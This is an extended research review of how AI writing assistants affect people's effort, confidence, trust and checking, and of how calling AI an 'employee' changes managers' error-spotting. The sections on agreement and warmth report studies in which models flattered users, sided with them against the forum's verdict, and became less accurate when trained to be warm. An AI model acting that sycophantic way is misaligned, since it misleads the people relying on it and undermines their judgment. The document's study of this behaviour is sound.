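Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment is also useful because its participants wrote whole stories. On the second day, the researchers randomly assigned students to one of three ways of working with ChatGPT 3.5. One group let the AI produce the ideas, outline, draft and edits, and only approved or rejected them. Another group came up with the ideas and outline alone, then had the AI write the story. The last group worked with the AI at every stage.

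The three groups took about the same time overall, so letting the AI plan as well as draft did not clearly save more time than letting it only draft. It also seems to have made the stories somewhat worse. Relative to their own stories from the day before, students who only approved the AI's work scored 0.43 points lower on a seven-point scale than those who worked with it throughout. The gap between the approvers and the students who planned alone was smaller (0.27) and could be due to chance. A late-2026 model might plan a much better story than ChatGPT 3.5 could, so this disadvantage may not last. Also, few writers outside the study would follow a rule against contributing ideas.

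In their written reflections, students who only approved the AI's work expressed less partnership with it than the other two groups did. One described feeling "super removed from the content of the story", while a student in the group that shared every stage with the AI wrote of a "true partnership". A language model coded the reflections, and a human coder rated a fifth of them as a check. Because the researchers assigned the working arrangements at random, the difference suggests that how people work with an assistant affects how they see it. It also shows that writers can hand over nearly everything to an assistant without feeling that they have a partner.

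### The brain-activity experiment

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, ran the best-known experiment on whether the order of unaided and assisted writing matters. Over three sessions, three groups of 18 people wrote essays with a chatbot, a search engine or no tools. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *MIT Study*, the chatbot used GPT-4o. The researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp and calculated how strongly the signals from different places were connected. Connectivity was strongest in people who wrote unaided and weakest in those who used the chatbot, who also struggled to quote from the essays they had just written.

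Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Those who switched from the chatbot to writing alone showed reduced brain connectivity in two frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues report that those who switched from writing alone to the chatbot had better recall and brain activity similar to that of search-engine users. Taken at face value, these results suggest that it is better to write alone first and bring in the AI later.

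The fourth session provides only weak evidence. Participants returned to topics they had already written about, so they may have been drawing on practice. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the original paper, point out that the experiment needed a group that kept the same tool while returning to a familiar topic. They also calculate that the design called for about 159 participants, assuming a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The usual standard is 80%, but 18 participants would be far too few by either standard.

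They also found a contradiction in the result that matters most here. One part of the paper says that people who moved from the chatbot to unaided writing quoted their essays more accurately than those who moved the other way, but the discussion says the opposite. It is also unclear how Kosmyna and colleagues corrected for their very large number of comparisons, which may have included up to 1,000 separate analyses of variance.

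The first three sessions are somewhat better evidence, but their meaning is uncertain. As Stanković and colleagues note, lower connectivity could reflect a different strategy or less motivation rather than less thought. People who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those who used no tools, so outside help alone does not explain the trouble with quoting. A simpler explanation is that people find it hard to quote sentences they didn't write.

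### When the assistant is taken away

Starting a task with AI help might make it harder to start the next one alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people, using fraction problems and reading comprehension questions. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and solution in advance, so participants could get the right answer just by typing "answer?". After roughly ten minutes, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor answering wrong affected their pay.

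The table gives the results for those last three problems, after the researchers excluded people who failed basic checks.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after losing AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
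| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed to solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could meet that requirement without knowing any arithmetic. The rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 people with it, so more of the weakest participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment instead excluded people based on an unaided test at the beginning, and the gap shrank to 6 points. The difference in skipping also became small enough to be due to chance. In the reading experiment, both differences were clear.

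The gap could reflect missed practice as much as any harm from the AI. By the final problems, people without the AI had worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems on their own, and Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people improve at them with practice. They say that, at a minimum, the AI displaced that practice. Missed practice is a weaker explanation for skipping, since someone who is out of practice can still try. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive.

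How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by people who never had the AI. But participants chose how to use the AI rather than being randomly assigned. Those who had it but didn't use it solved 89%. They had worked alone, just like the people without the AI, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. Similar differences may separate those who asked for hints from those who asked for answers.

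Longer use can produce the same pattern, at least in mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it.

### How far this applies to writing

None of Liu and colleagues' participants did any writing. A fraction problem has one answer, so once the AI gives it, there is nothing left to do. A writer who gets a paragraph from an AI still has decisions to make, which gives her practice in reviewing. If she edits thoroughly, she may keep using her judgment but lose practice in putting ideas into words. In writing, the closest parallel to typing "answer?" is pasting in a paragraph without reading it.

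Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues describe four studies in *Research*, an article on the American Association for Physician Leadership's site. More than 3,500 people did workplace tasks such as writing Facebook posts, drafting e-mails and brainstorming. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did a different one alone, while others did both alone. The ChatGPT users produced better work on the first task. When they moved on to the unaided task, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, Fortune (2025) reported.

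Their performance on the second task changed much less. According to Dataconomy (2025), people who had used ChatGPT did no better on it than the others, and in some cases slightly worse. For writing, there is decent evidence that brief AI help makes the next unaided task less appealing, but only weak evidence that it makes the result worse.

The researchers think people who use AI lose motivation because they feel less in charge of the work. Yet participants felt more in control once they were working alone, and they still lost interest. Contrast might explain this better. Writing an e-mail unaided may seem tedious to someone who has just watched a program write a good one. This is close to Liu and colleagues' idea about how long a task ought to take. Both teams measured people almost immediately afterwards, and the effect could wear off by the next morning.

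The feeling that editing is easier could also grow over time. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) proposes a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students hand work to AI, get worse at doing it themselves, and so have more reason to hand over the next piece. The proposal is based on students' routine use of AI and their trust in it. Nobody has yet followed writers for long enough to see whether the cycle occurs.

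### Students for whom the work changed

Some students find that writing with AI takes more thought. Abram Anders and Emily Dux Speltz studied 38 undergraduates in an experimental course on AI and writing in 2023 and 2024. The students had to put more effort into planning, evaluating and revising, and into deciding what to delegate, The Jerusalem Post reports. A journalism student found that ChatGPT's opening lines for news stories didn't follow the conventions of news writing. The student got more useful help by explaining those conventions and asking for comments on an opening they had already written. In another exercise, students generated convincing falsehoods with invented sources to see how little the quality of prose has to do with its accuracy.

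These findings agree with the account based on Flower and Hayes, in which a machine draft moves the work from translating to reviewing. But the evidence comes from students' reflections on their own thinking, written for a course that encouraged this kind of thinking. Models have also improved much since 2023, so a student today might find less to correct.

Other students mostly don't ask for a draft. Sarah Madsen Hardy and colleagues studied writing classes at Boston University where students had ChatGPT Plus and could submit work with up to 50% machine text if they marked it in blue. Petrova (2026) reports in *Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint* that only 18.6% of 290 prompts asked for new text. About a quarter asked for help with revision, and many asked for explanations of readings or concepts. Across 50 papers, 8.2% of the words were in blue,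 and more than half of the students used no machine text word for word.

Most students began by asking ChatGPT for help with planning and finding sources, and requests for text usually came in the last quarter of a chat. They used it to get started, but seldom by having it write something for them to edit. The blue text doesn't show how much of the planning came from ChatGPT, so a paper with little machine wording could still rely heavily on ChatGPT's ideas. The students also volunteered their papers after the course, and those who had relied on ChatGPT most may not have shared theirs.

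Instructors in both courses taught students how to use AI critically, and at Boston they also met students to discuss drafts in progress. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* found that neither academic seniority nor experience with AI was enough to make students reflective users. The teaching may therefore have made the difference, but neither study compared its students with a similar class that had the same tools without this instruction.

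## How trust and self-confidence change during a writing session

After the first paragraph, a writer may return to the assistant many times before finishing the text. Each reply gives her more evidence of what the assistant can do, and she may compare it with what she could have written herself. Park and colleagues tracked both judgments by asking 302 people for ratings at every turn of the conversation.

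### Ratings at every turn

The participants were native English speakers who had used a language model in the past month. They had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words, with GPT-4.1 in a chat panel beside the text. The essay question came from an American exam for advanced high-school students, and the writers of the best 10% of essays earned double pay. Before sending another request, participants had to rate, from 1 to 7, their confidence that they could complete the task on their own (self-efficacy) and their trust in the model to support them. They made 4.67 requests on average.

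Self-efficacy fell by 0.115 points per turn and trust rose by 0.111. Over five turns, that is a fall of 0.58 and a rise of 0.56, so trust rises by about 1.1 points relative to self-efficacy. These figures come from a statistical model that lets each person start at a different level and change at a different rate. The simple averages of the changes between turns are a little larger (−0.16 for self-efficacy and +0.14 for trust), which would give a fall of 0.8 and a rise of 0.7 over five turns.

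Most participants' ratings did not clearly change. The researchers counted only changes of at least two points, since smaller ones could be noise.

| Pattern during the session | Self-efficacy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| No clear change | 56.6% | 76.5% |
| Fell | 27.5% | 1.0% |
| Fell, then recovered | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| Rose | 4.0% | 15.6% |
| Rose, then returned | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Part of this pattern arises because scores near the top of the scale have little room to rise. People whose trust clearly rose had started at 4.00 on average, compared with 5.96 for those whose trust stayed stable. Park and colleagues conclude that trust grows mainly in people who begin with less of it. But nobody who starts at 6 or 7 can gain two points on a seven-point scale, which accounts for some of the difference. Self-efficacy also started at about 6 in the three largest groups, so it could fall a long way but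 barely rise.

Self-efficacy fell more slowly in people who trusted the model more. The estimated fall over five turns was 0.39 points for someone whose trust was one point above average and 0.77 points for someone one point below. The researchers suggest that trust may protect self-efficacy. People who felt the essay was going well may instead have rated both their trust and their self-efficacy higher.

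### Requests for edits and requests for feedback

Participants whose self-efficacy fell devoted a larger share of their requests to direct edits, such as polishing a draft, than those whose self-efficacy stayed stable. They also more often asked for a draft and then an edit of it, or for one edit after another. Participants whose self-efficacy fell and then recovered asked for feedback more than those whose self-efficacy stayed low.

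Park and colleagues' explanation is that feedback leaves the writer to decide what to change, while an edit takes that decision away. This is plausible, but participants chose their own requests. Their self-efficacy was lower on turns when they asked for edits than on turns when they asked for ideas, information or feedback, so they may have asked for edits because they already felt less able. The evidence on recovery is also limited, since only 33 people recovered and only 7.4% of requests were for feedback.

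Participants whose self-efficacy fell used more of the model's wording and ideas in their essays than those whose self-efficacy stayed stable, according to the overlap measures. The recovered group was in between and did not clearly differ from either. Feelings of ownership were strongest in the stable group and weakest in the group whose self-efficacy fell, and all three groups clearly differed. The stable group also felt more in control of the writing than the other two. Groups that borrowed more felt less like the author, so people's sense of authorship was fairly accurate at the group level.

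Trust showed no such link. Participants whose trust rose and those whose trust stayed stable had similar overlap with the model's text and similar feelings of ownership. This is weak evidence that reliance depends on self-confidence and not on trust, because the two groups finished with similar levels of trust. Those whose trust rose had started at about 4 and gained at least two points, which brought them roughly to where the stable group had been all along.

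Participants whose trust rose asked for more information, such as background on the topic or evidence for an argument. Writers most need to check a model's output when it states facts, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone checked the facts they were given.

### What the experiment leaves open

Everyone in the experiment wrote with AI, so the experiment can't show that the model caused the loss of confidence. A person writing without AI might also feel less sure of finishing with ten minutes left. Participants also rated their confidence in academic writing generally before the task, but their confidence in completing this particular essay during it. Some of the early drop may have come from seeing the topic.

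The experiment also doesn't show that the growing trust was mistaken. GPT-4.1 can write a competent short essay, and people whose trust began at 4 out of 7 may have been too sceptical. Park and colleagues scored the essays to award the bonuses, but they did not test whether trust matched the quality or accuracy of what the model wrote.

Park and colleagues also did not ask participants whether they saw the model as a tool or a collaborator. They suggest that people's requests reveal which view they hold, but the GhostWriter participants mostly gave the AI orders, even though many of them called it a collaborator. Park and colleagues' results are therefore about confidence, trust and use, and give little evidence about whether seeing the model as a collaborator produced any of them.

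### Text that looks finished

Trust in the assistant can rise even when its output doesn't improve. Park and colleagues propose that because an essay has no single right answer, people judge replies by how fluent and coherent they are, and count each fluent reply as a success. A writer would then see frequent evidence that the model is competent but very little evidence of her own competence. The researchers did not test this, but it fits current models, whose prose is nearly always fluent whether or not its facts are right.

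*The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 multi-turn conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in January 2026. In 12.3% of them, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in those conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely than users in the others to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts, and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

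People may question a document less because it looks finished. Anthropic also suggests other explanations, including that some artifacts, such as a screen design, need less factual precision than a legal analysis, and that users may test the result outside the chat. If a writer looks up a date in a book, for example, the chat doesn't show it.

The drop in questioning is a little surprising because users also refined their artifacts more, and across the whole sample, conversations with refinement were 5.6 times as likely to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning. Perhaps users were often asking for changes such as a shorter introduction or a different layout, which improve the document but don't involve checking its claims.

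### Agreement

Sycophancy, or undue agreement and flattery, has a better-established effect on trust. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how common it is. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

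The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined facing a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either tended to take their side or did not. In the experiments that compared trust in AI replies, participants trusted the agreeable AI's ability 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale. After the live conversation, those with the agreeable model were also about one point more convinced that they had been right, and they were more willing to use the model again.

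In the imagined dilemmas, people trusted the agreeable reply more, even though it was the worse advice by the forum's standard. The live conversations had no outside verdict on who was right. The comparison also left out neutral replies, because people often took them as approval. Without that baseline, the difference in trust may reflect criticism lowering it as much as agreement raising it.

Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but replies that agreed with them influenced both groups to a similar degree. Being sceptical of AI therefore did not clearly protect participants from its influence. This weakens the idea that a writer has to trust an assistant before it can change her judgment.

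None of this research involved writing. The closest parallel is a writer who asks an assistant whether her argument works and is told that it is compelling. Park and colleagues' participants who regained confidence had asked for more feedback, but that may not be a good sign, because a flattering reviewer could restore confidence in a weak draft as easily as in a strong one. Praise alone gives the writer no reason to look at the draft again, whereas a rewrite at least shows her that it could be different.

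### Warmth

The evidence is mixed on whether a warm tone affects trust in the same way as agreement. Kadambi and colleagues found that people trusted warmer chatbots more. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from agreement and found that a warm, humanlike style had no overall effect on trust. It only slightly changed how much agreement raised trust in the AI system's integrity.

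Warmth may still matter because it can change the answers themselves. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026, *Nature*) tested GPT-4o and four smaller models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer while keeping the content the same. They trained each model further on the rewritten replies, then compared it with the original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

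The warm models gave wrong answers 7.43 percentage points more often on average. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four question sets range from 4.9 to 8.6. When the user stated a false belief with the question, the gap grew to 11 points. A writer does something similar when she asks for a paragraph about a treaty and adds that she thinks it dates from 1921.

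Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, which suggests that the problem was warmth rather than the extra training. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

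Ibrahim and colleagues tested models without users, so they can't say whether people trusted the less accurate answers. The models are also old by late 2026, and a company could train a newer one to be both friendly and accurate. Still, the experiment shows why a writer shouldn't assume that a friendlier version of an assistant differs only in style.

### Who checks the output

People may check an AI's output less as their trust in it rises and their confidence in their own ability falls. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. They used products such as ChatGPT and Copilot at least once a week, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). For each occasion, they said whether they had thought critically,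 for instance by verifying a claim or adjusting the tone, and how much effort it took.

In Lee and colleagues' survey, respondents who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own ability to do the task reported more. If the same links hold within a session, the changes Park and colleagues measured should both lead a writer to check less as she goes on. Neither study tested this, because Park and colleagues didn't measure checking and Lee and colleagues didn't follow anyone over time.

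The survey can't show that confidence in AI stops people from thinking critically. Workers may be most confident in AI for routine tasks that need little thought, although the analysis controlled for some features of the task. The survey also relies on workers' own accounts of their thinking. A worker who reads a paragraph carefully and decides to leave it unchanged has thought critically, but may not remember making an effort.

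In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed twenty professionals at a large technology company during a 30-minute data-analysis task. The participants thought aloud as they worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran as an agent that could write and execute code. They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Participants were told in the instructions that the data did not record who had left, so they had to find a reasonable substitute.

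On its own, the agent made a circular argument. For example, it might label employees as likely to leave because their working hours had dropped, then "predict" those labels from the same working hours. The resulting accuracy was high but meaningless. A writer makes the same mistake if she defines good schools as those with small classes and then concludes that good schools tend to have small classes.

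Of the 15 participants who produced a working model, 11 submitted one with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it. Four of them were experts in data analysis. Expertise helped more with understanding. Experts averaged 51% on questions about their own analysis, compared with 22% for novices. But three of the eight experts handed most of the work to the agent and scored zero. One novice submitted a complete analysis after sending only two prompts and could not explain how it worked.

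In a study of 20 people, those who said beforehand that they trusted AI more were more confident in the result (a correlation of .68) and more satisfied, but their work was no more complete or valid. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and quality. Trust also correlated with expertise (.51), so some of the confidence may have come from knowing the subject.

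Distrust did not reliably lead to checking either. The participant who trusted AI least, a designer, said she felt "uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." She kept reading the output but admitted that she couldn't pick out problems, so her reading and distrust were of limited use. Two other participants asked the AI to review its own work, and neither found the circular argument.

Novices also misjudged how involved they were. Before the task, participants rated how much they usually direct AI themselves on a five-point scale, and the researchers later rated how much each one did so during the task. Novices rated themselves an average of 1.08 points higher than the researchers did, while experts were close to accurate. The task was unfamiliar, so some novices may have been right about their normal work. Even so, the gap is a reason to doubt surveys in which people report careful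 checking.

In a separate exercise without AI, participants reviewed an analysis that contained mistakes. More than half of them caught most of the mistakes that were visible in the text, but almost nobody caught the ones that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. For example, no participant noticed that one passage discussed the meaning of a negative correlation when the actual figure was −0.005, practically zero. Writers could have the same difficulty with a summary that misstates its source, because the error isn't apparent without checking the source.

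### How people react to errors they see

Errors can reduce excessive trust only if people notice them. Anthis and colleagues made errors easy to notice by having participants guess whether an AI tool would draw each of ten diagrams correctly, see the results, and then read a summary that included the error rate. Participants' bids to use the tool still fell much less than its expected value did. Writers get no such summary, so their trust probably responds even less to errors.

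The experiment also tested whether the kind of error matters. Some participants saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex. The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more, because a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. The two groups' average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Failures on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more.

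This matters for writing because language models can be good at things people find hard and bad at things they find easy. An assistant might restructure a long argument well and then miscount the words in it. If people reacted strongly to simple mistakes, they might abandon a useful assistant over a wrong word count. The experiment found little sign of such a reaction, but it used short demonstrations of a diagram tool, with errors the researchers had arranged.

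### Overreliance as models make fewer errors

Writers can be right to check less as models improve. Suppose an assistant writes 20 factual claims for an article, and checking a claim always reveals whether it is wrong. The expected number of errors that reach readers is then 20 times the share of claims that are wrong, times the share the writer leaves unchecked.

A careful writer whose articles each contain 20 claims uses an older model that gets 5% of them wrong. If she leaves 20% of the claims unchecked, she publishes 20 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.2 errors per article. If she switches to a newer model that gets 0.5% wrong, relaxes, and leaves 80% unchecked, she publishes 20 × 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.08 errors, fewer than before. But if the newer model got 2% wrong, she would publish 0.32 errors, more than with the older model. Because she leaves four times as many claims unchecked, she publishes fewer errors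 only if the newer model's error rate is less than a quarter of the older one's.

The writer therefore needs a rough idea of how often the model is wrong, which is hard to judge from fluency, agreement or a pleasant session. The remaining errors may also be harder to find. In Ma and colleagues' study, Sonnet 4.6 gave participants a polished analysis with a flaw that most of them couldn't see, and the excellent accuracy score made the analysis look even better.

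Some harms occur even when the assistant makes no errors. Lee and colleagues point out that accepting a correct but mediocre answer is not overreliance in the strict sense of accepting wrong recommendations. A writer who settles for one can still miss a better argument. The broader definition of overreliance for writing covers some of these cases, but not everything she loses by not doing the work.

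One such loss is understanding of the work. A participant in Ma and colleagues' study said that after exploring the data himself he would "immediately know what I need to look at", while going back over work the AI had built was harder. Another said he wouldn't hand over the whole task if he had to present the result to his company's leaders and answer for it. A student defending a thesis or an official answering questions about a report also has to explain the work, even if every sentence in it is true.

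*Who Thinks First?* (2026) makes a related argument that handing work to AI becomes a concern when it replaces the thinking people do to form their own views. A perfect model would not remove this problem and could make it worse, because people would have less reason to do that thinking themselves. Similarly, if writers' self-efficacy falls because the assistant's sentences are better than theirs, as Park and colleagues suggest, improving those sentences should lower it further.

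Little of this matters for a meeting reminder, but the thinking may be a large part of the reason for writing a personal essay or a policy recommendation.

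## What calling AI an employee or teammate does to checking

Employers often decide what role an AI system will have before their staff have used it. *Teammate framing* means presenting an AI system as a colleague, employee or team member instead of a tool. In 2024 the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" much as it did people, then dropped part of the plan after complaints (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). In *Creating AI Coworkers*, Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) registered a trial at a consulting firm where employees train "AI coworkers" on their own knowledge and half of the employees get credit for doing so.

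Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. Among managers whose firms had AI on a chart, 51% said the firm presented AI as a teammate and 76% said it presented AI as a tool, so some firms used both descriptions.

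Kropp, Bedard and colleagues at the BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's research arm, say leaders hope that calling AI an employee or teammate will make it feel less foreign to staff and show investors that the company is ambitious. The same team, which also includes Emma Wiles of Boston University, tested how this framing affects people who have to approve an AI system's work.

### Three labels for the same documents

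About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back for the experiment. The researchers dropped 44 who failed an attention check and analysed the other 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers read job descriptions and finance managers read budgets. One job description required more than ten years' experience for an entry-level post, and one budget included a claim that a contract would cut costs, although the attached spreadsheet showed them rising, according to State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026).

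Managers in the same field all got the same drafts, and the researchers randomly varied the introduction. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from an employee who reported to them, either an AI named ALEX-3 or a human named Alex. The managers never interacted with an AI model, so the results don't depend on how capable one was.

The introductions differed in more than the label. In the tool version, the manager had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it. In the employee version, ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, appeared on the department's chart and had drafted the documents. Any difference in checking could therefore come from the word "employee", the name, the six months on the team, or the idea that someone other than the manager did the work.

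Across all 813 managers, describing the author as an AI employee instead of an AI tool had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. Managers caught about 41% of the planted errors with either label. The margin of error was about 4 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small average effect but probably not a large one. The label may have been a weak cue, since almost a quarter of the tool group could not correctly say afterwards who had drafted the documents.

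The results looked different among managers whose companies already list AI agents on a chart. The table shows how each outcome changed, in percentage points, when "AI employee" replaced "AI tool".

| Measure | Change, all managers | Change, firms with AI on charts | Average with the tool label in those firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | −0.3 | −7.1 | 37% |
| F1 score | −0.3 | −6.9 | 44% |
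| Asked for another review | +2.2 | +22.1 | 50% |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves | −1.5 | −9.3 | 51% |
| Responsibility managers gave the AI system | +3.1 | +8.4 | 19% |

The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that a manager caught with the share of her flags that were correct. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and she flags 12 passages, 8 of them correctly. She has caught 40% of the errors and 67% of her flags are correct, so her F1 score is 50%. In firms that list AI on their organization charts, the F1 score fell by about 16% of its starting value, and requests for another review rose by 44%.

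Wiles and colleagues attribute the pattern to the label's credibility. Managers take the label "AI employee" seriously and act on it only if their company already has an AI agent on its organizational chart.

### How much weight the subgroup can bear

Bedard (2026) registered the experiment as *AI Framing and Review Behavior* a few days before it began. The public registration lists error detection and requests for further review among the main outcomes, but it doesn't mention comparing firms with and without AI on their org charts. The detailed analysis plan is not public. Ragnar Heil, who builds AI agents for companies, writes in a blog post also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart* that this comparison was not the main one the researchers had preregistered, and he treats the result as a pattern rather than a law (Heil, 2026).

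An effect in one of many possible subgroups could be due to chance, but two things support this one. The managers answered the question about charts before they saw any label, so the label can't have influenced their answers. The researchers also split the sample by daily AI use, industry and company size, and none of those splits produced the same pattern.

But companies chose for themselves whether to put AI on their org charts, and the managers at those that did differ from the others in other ways. For instance, 43% of respondents at companies with AI on the chart were managers rather than directors or executives, compared with 30% at other companies. More junior managers might be quicker to ask for a second opinion on an AI employee's work, and the researchers don't report testing whether seniority affected the results.

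The subgroup is also small. If it included 23% of the 813 managers, each label had only about 60 of them. The difference between the two kinds of firm was clear for requests for review, significant at the usual 5% level for error detection, and significant only at the looser 10% level for responsibility.

The statistical model probably also makes several of these effects look too large. To gain precision, the researchers assumed that the difference between the human and tool labels is the same in firms with and without AI on charts. That assumption fails badly for the responsibility managers gave the AI system. Managers who read about a human author gave it none in either kind of firm, while those who read about a tool gave it 12% in firms without AI on charts and 19% in firms with it. Because the model averages over the two labels, it estimates about 16% for the tool group in firms with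 AI on charts, and it measures the effect of "AI employee" from that figure instead of the observed 19%.

A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that managers in these firms gave ALEX-3 about 25% of the responsibility, which is 5 or 6 points more than the tool group actually gave the AI, not 8. By the same calculation, managers' own responsibility fell by about 5 points instead of 9, errors caught fell by about 5 points instead of 7, and requests for review rose by about 19 points instead of 22. These figures are approximate because the statistical model also adjusts for factors such as the manager's field. With about 60 people per label, only the rise in requests would still be clearly larger than chance would produce.

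There is fairly good evidence that the label made these managers ask for more review, and weaker evidence that it made them check less carefully.

### When asking for another review makes sense

Asking for another review was often the right decision in this experiment, although it can also be a way of avoiding work. A manager who asked gained three reward tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more. Managers caught 41% on average, so most of them stood to gain by asking.

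In firms that list AI on their organization charts, managers who read about an AI employee made the right choice about whether to ask more often, by about 17 percentage points as estimated by the statistical model. This may be because they asked more often, not because they judged their own work better, since any group that asks more often will be right more often when most people should ask. Still, the result fits poorly with State of Brand's description of the requests as "unnecessary escalation".

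Whether the extra reviews make up for weaker checking depends on how good the second reviewer is. Suppose a set of documents has 100 errors and the researchers' estimates are accurate. When the AI is labeled a tool, a manager catches 37 errors and asks for a second review half of the time. When it is labeled an employee, she catches 30 and asks 72% of the time.

| Errors caught out of 100 | Tool label | AI employee label |
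|---|---|---|
| By the manager alone | 37 | 30 |
| In total, if a second reviewer finds 40% of the rest | 50 | 50 |
| In total, if a second reviewer finds 20% of the rest | 43 | 40 |

If the second reviewer finds 40% of the remaining errors, the documents end up equally good, though a colleague has spent extra time on them. She may well find fewer, because somebody has already missed these errors and because she might also assume that checking an AI employee's work is another person's job. Wiles and colleagues did not observe any later review, as Heil points out, so the experiment can't show whether the final documents would have been worse.

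### Where the 18% comes from

The March 2026 draft is marked "preliminary", and its subtitle has changed at least twice since. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July version about "Delegation and Oversight". In November, Heil described one about "Delegation and Accountability". The findings seem to have stayed much the same, with no significant average effect on error detection but a drop among managers whose firms have AI on charts.

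Accounts differ on the size of that drop. It is 16% in the March draft and in HCAMag, 17% in Heil's post, and 18% in BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of the researchers' article in *Harvard Business Review*. This may be partly because they use different measures. In the March draft, the F1 score fell by 16%, but the share of errors caught fell by about 19%. BCG's "identified 18% fewer errors" seems to mean the share of errors caught, perhaps from a slightly revised analysis.

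BCG's summary attributes the 18% to a study of more than 1,200 managers, which is the number who took the survey. The 18% seems to describe the small group whose firms have AI on their org charts, which is how State of Brand presents it in an account of the same article. A reader of BCG's summary would conclude that the label affects managers in general. Rogelberg's article in *Fortune* also omits the null average result and the subgroup, but Krass reports both in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. The omission probably began when someone condensed the findings for a business audience, since the researchers state the average result plainly in their draft.

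Rogelberg also writes that people in the AI employee group worried 7% more about losing their jobs and had 10% less trust in how their company would use AI. In the March draft, the label had no clear effect on worry about jobs. Managers reported more worry and less trust when their own leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, but this is a survey correlation. Companies planning to replace staff may be more likely to call AI an employee, which would produce the correlation even if the wording had no effect.

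Kropp and colleagues also say that treating AI as an employee doesn't meaningfully increase people's intention to adopt it. But their experiment had little room to show an increase, because 89% of managers in the tool group already wanted to adopt AI.

### Whose mistake it is

Wiles used the example of a spreadsheet to explain the proposed mechanism to HCAMag. People who find an error in their own spreadsheet think they made a mistake. If they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to think the mistake was Steve's. Krass reports that one manager told the researchers his company has an agent called Kevin, and that when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

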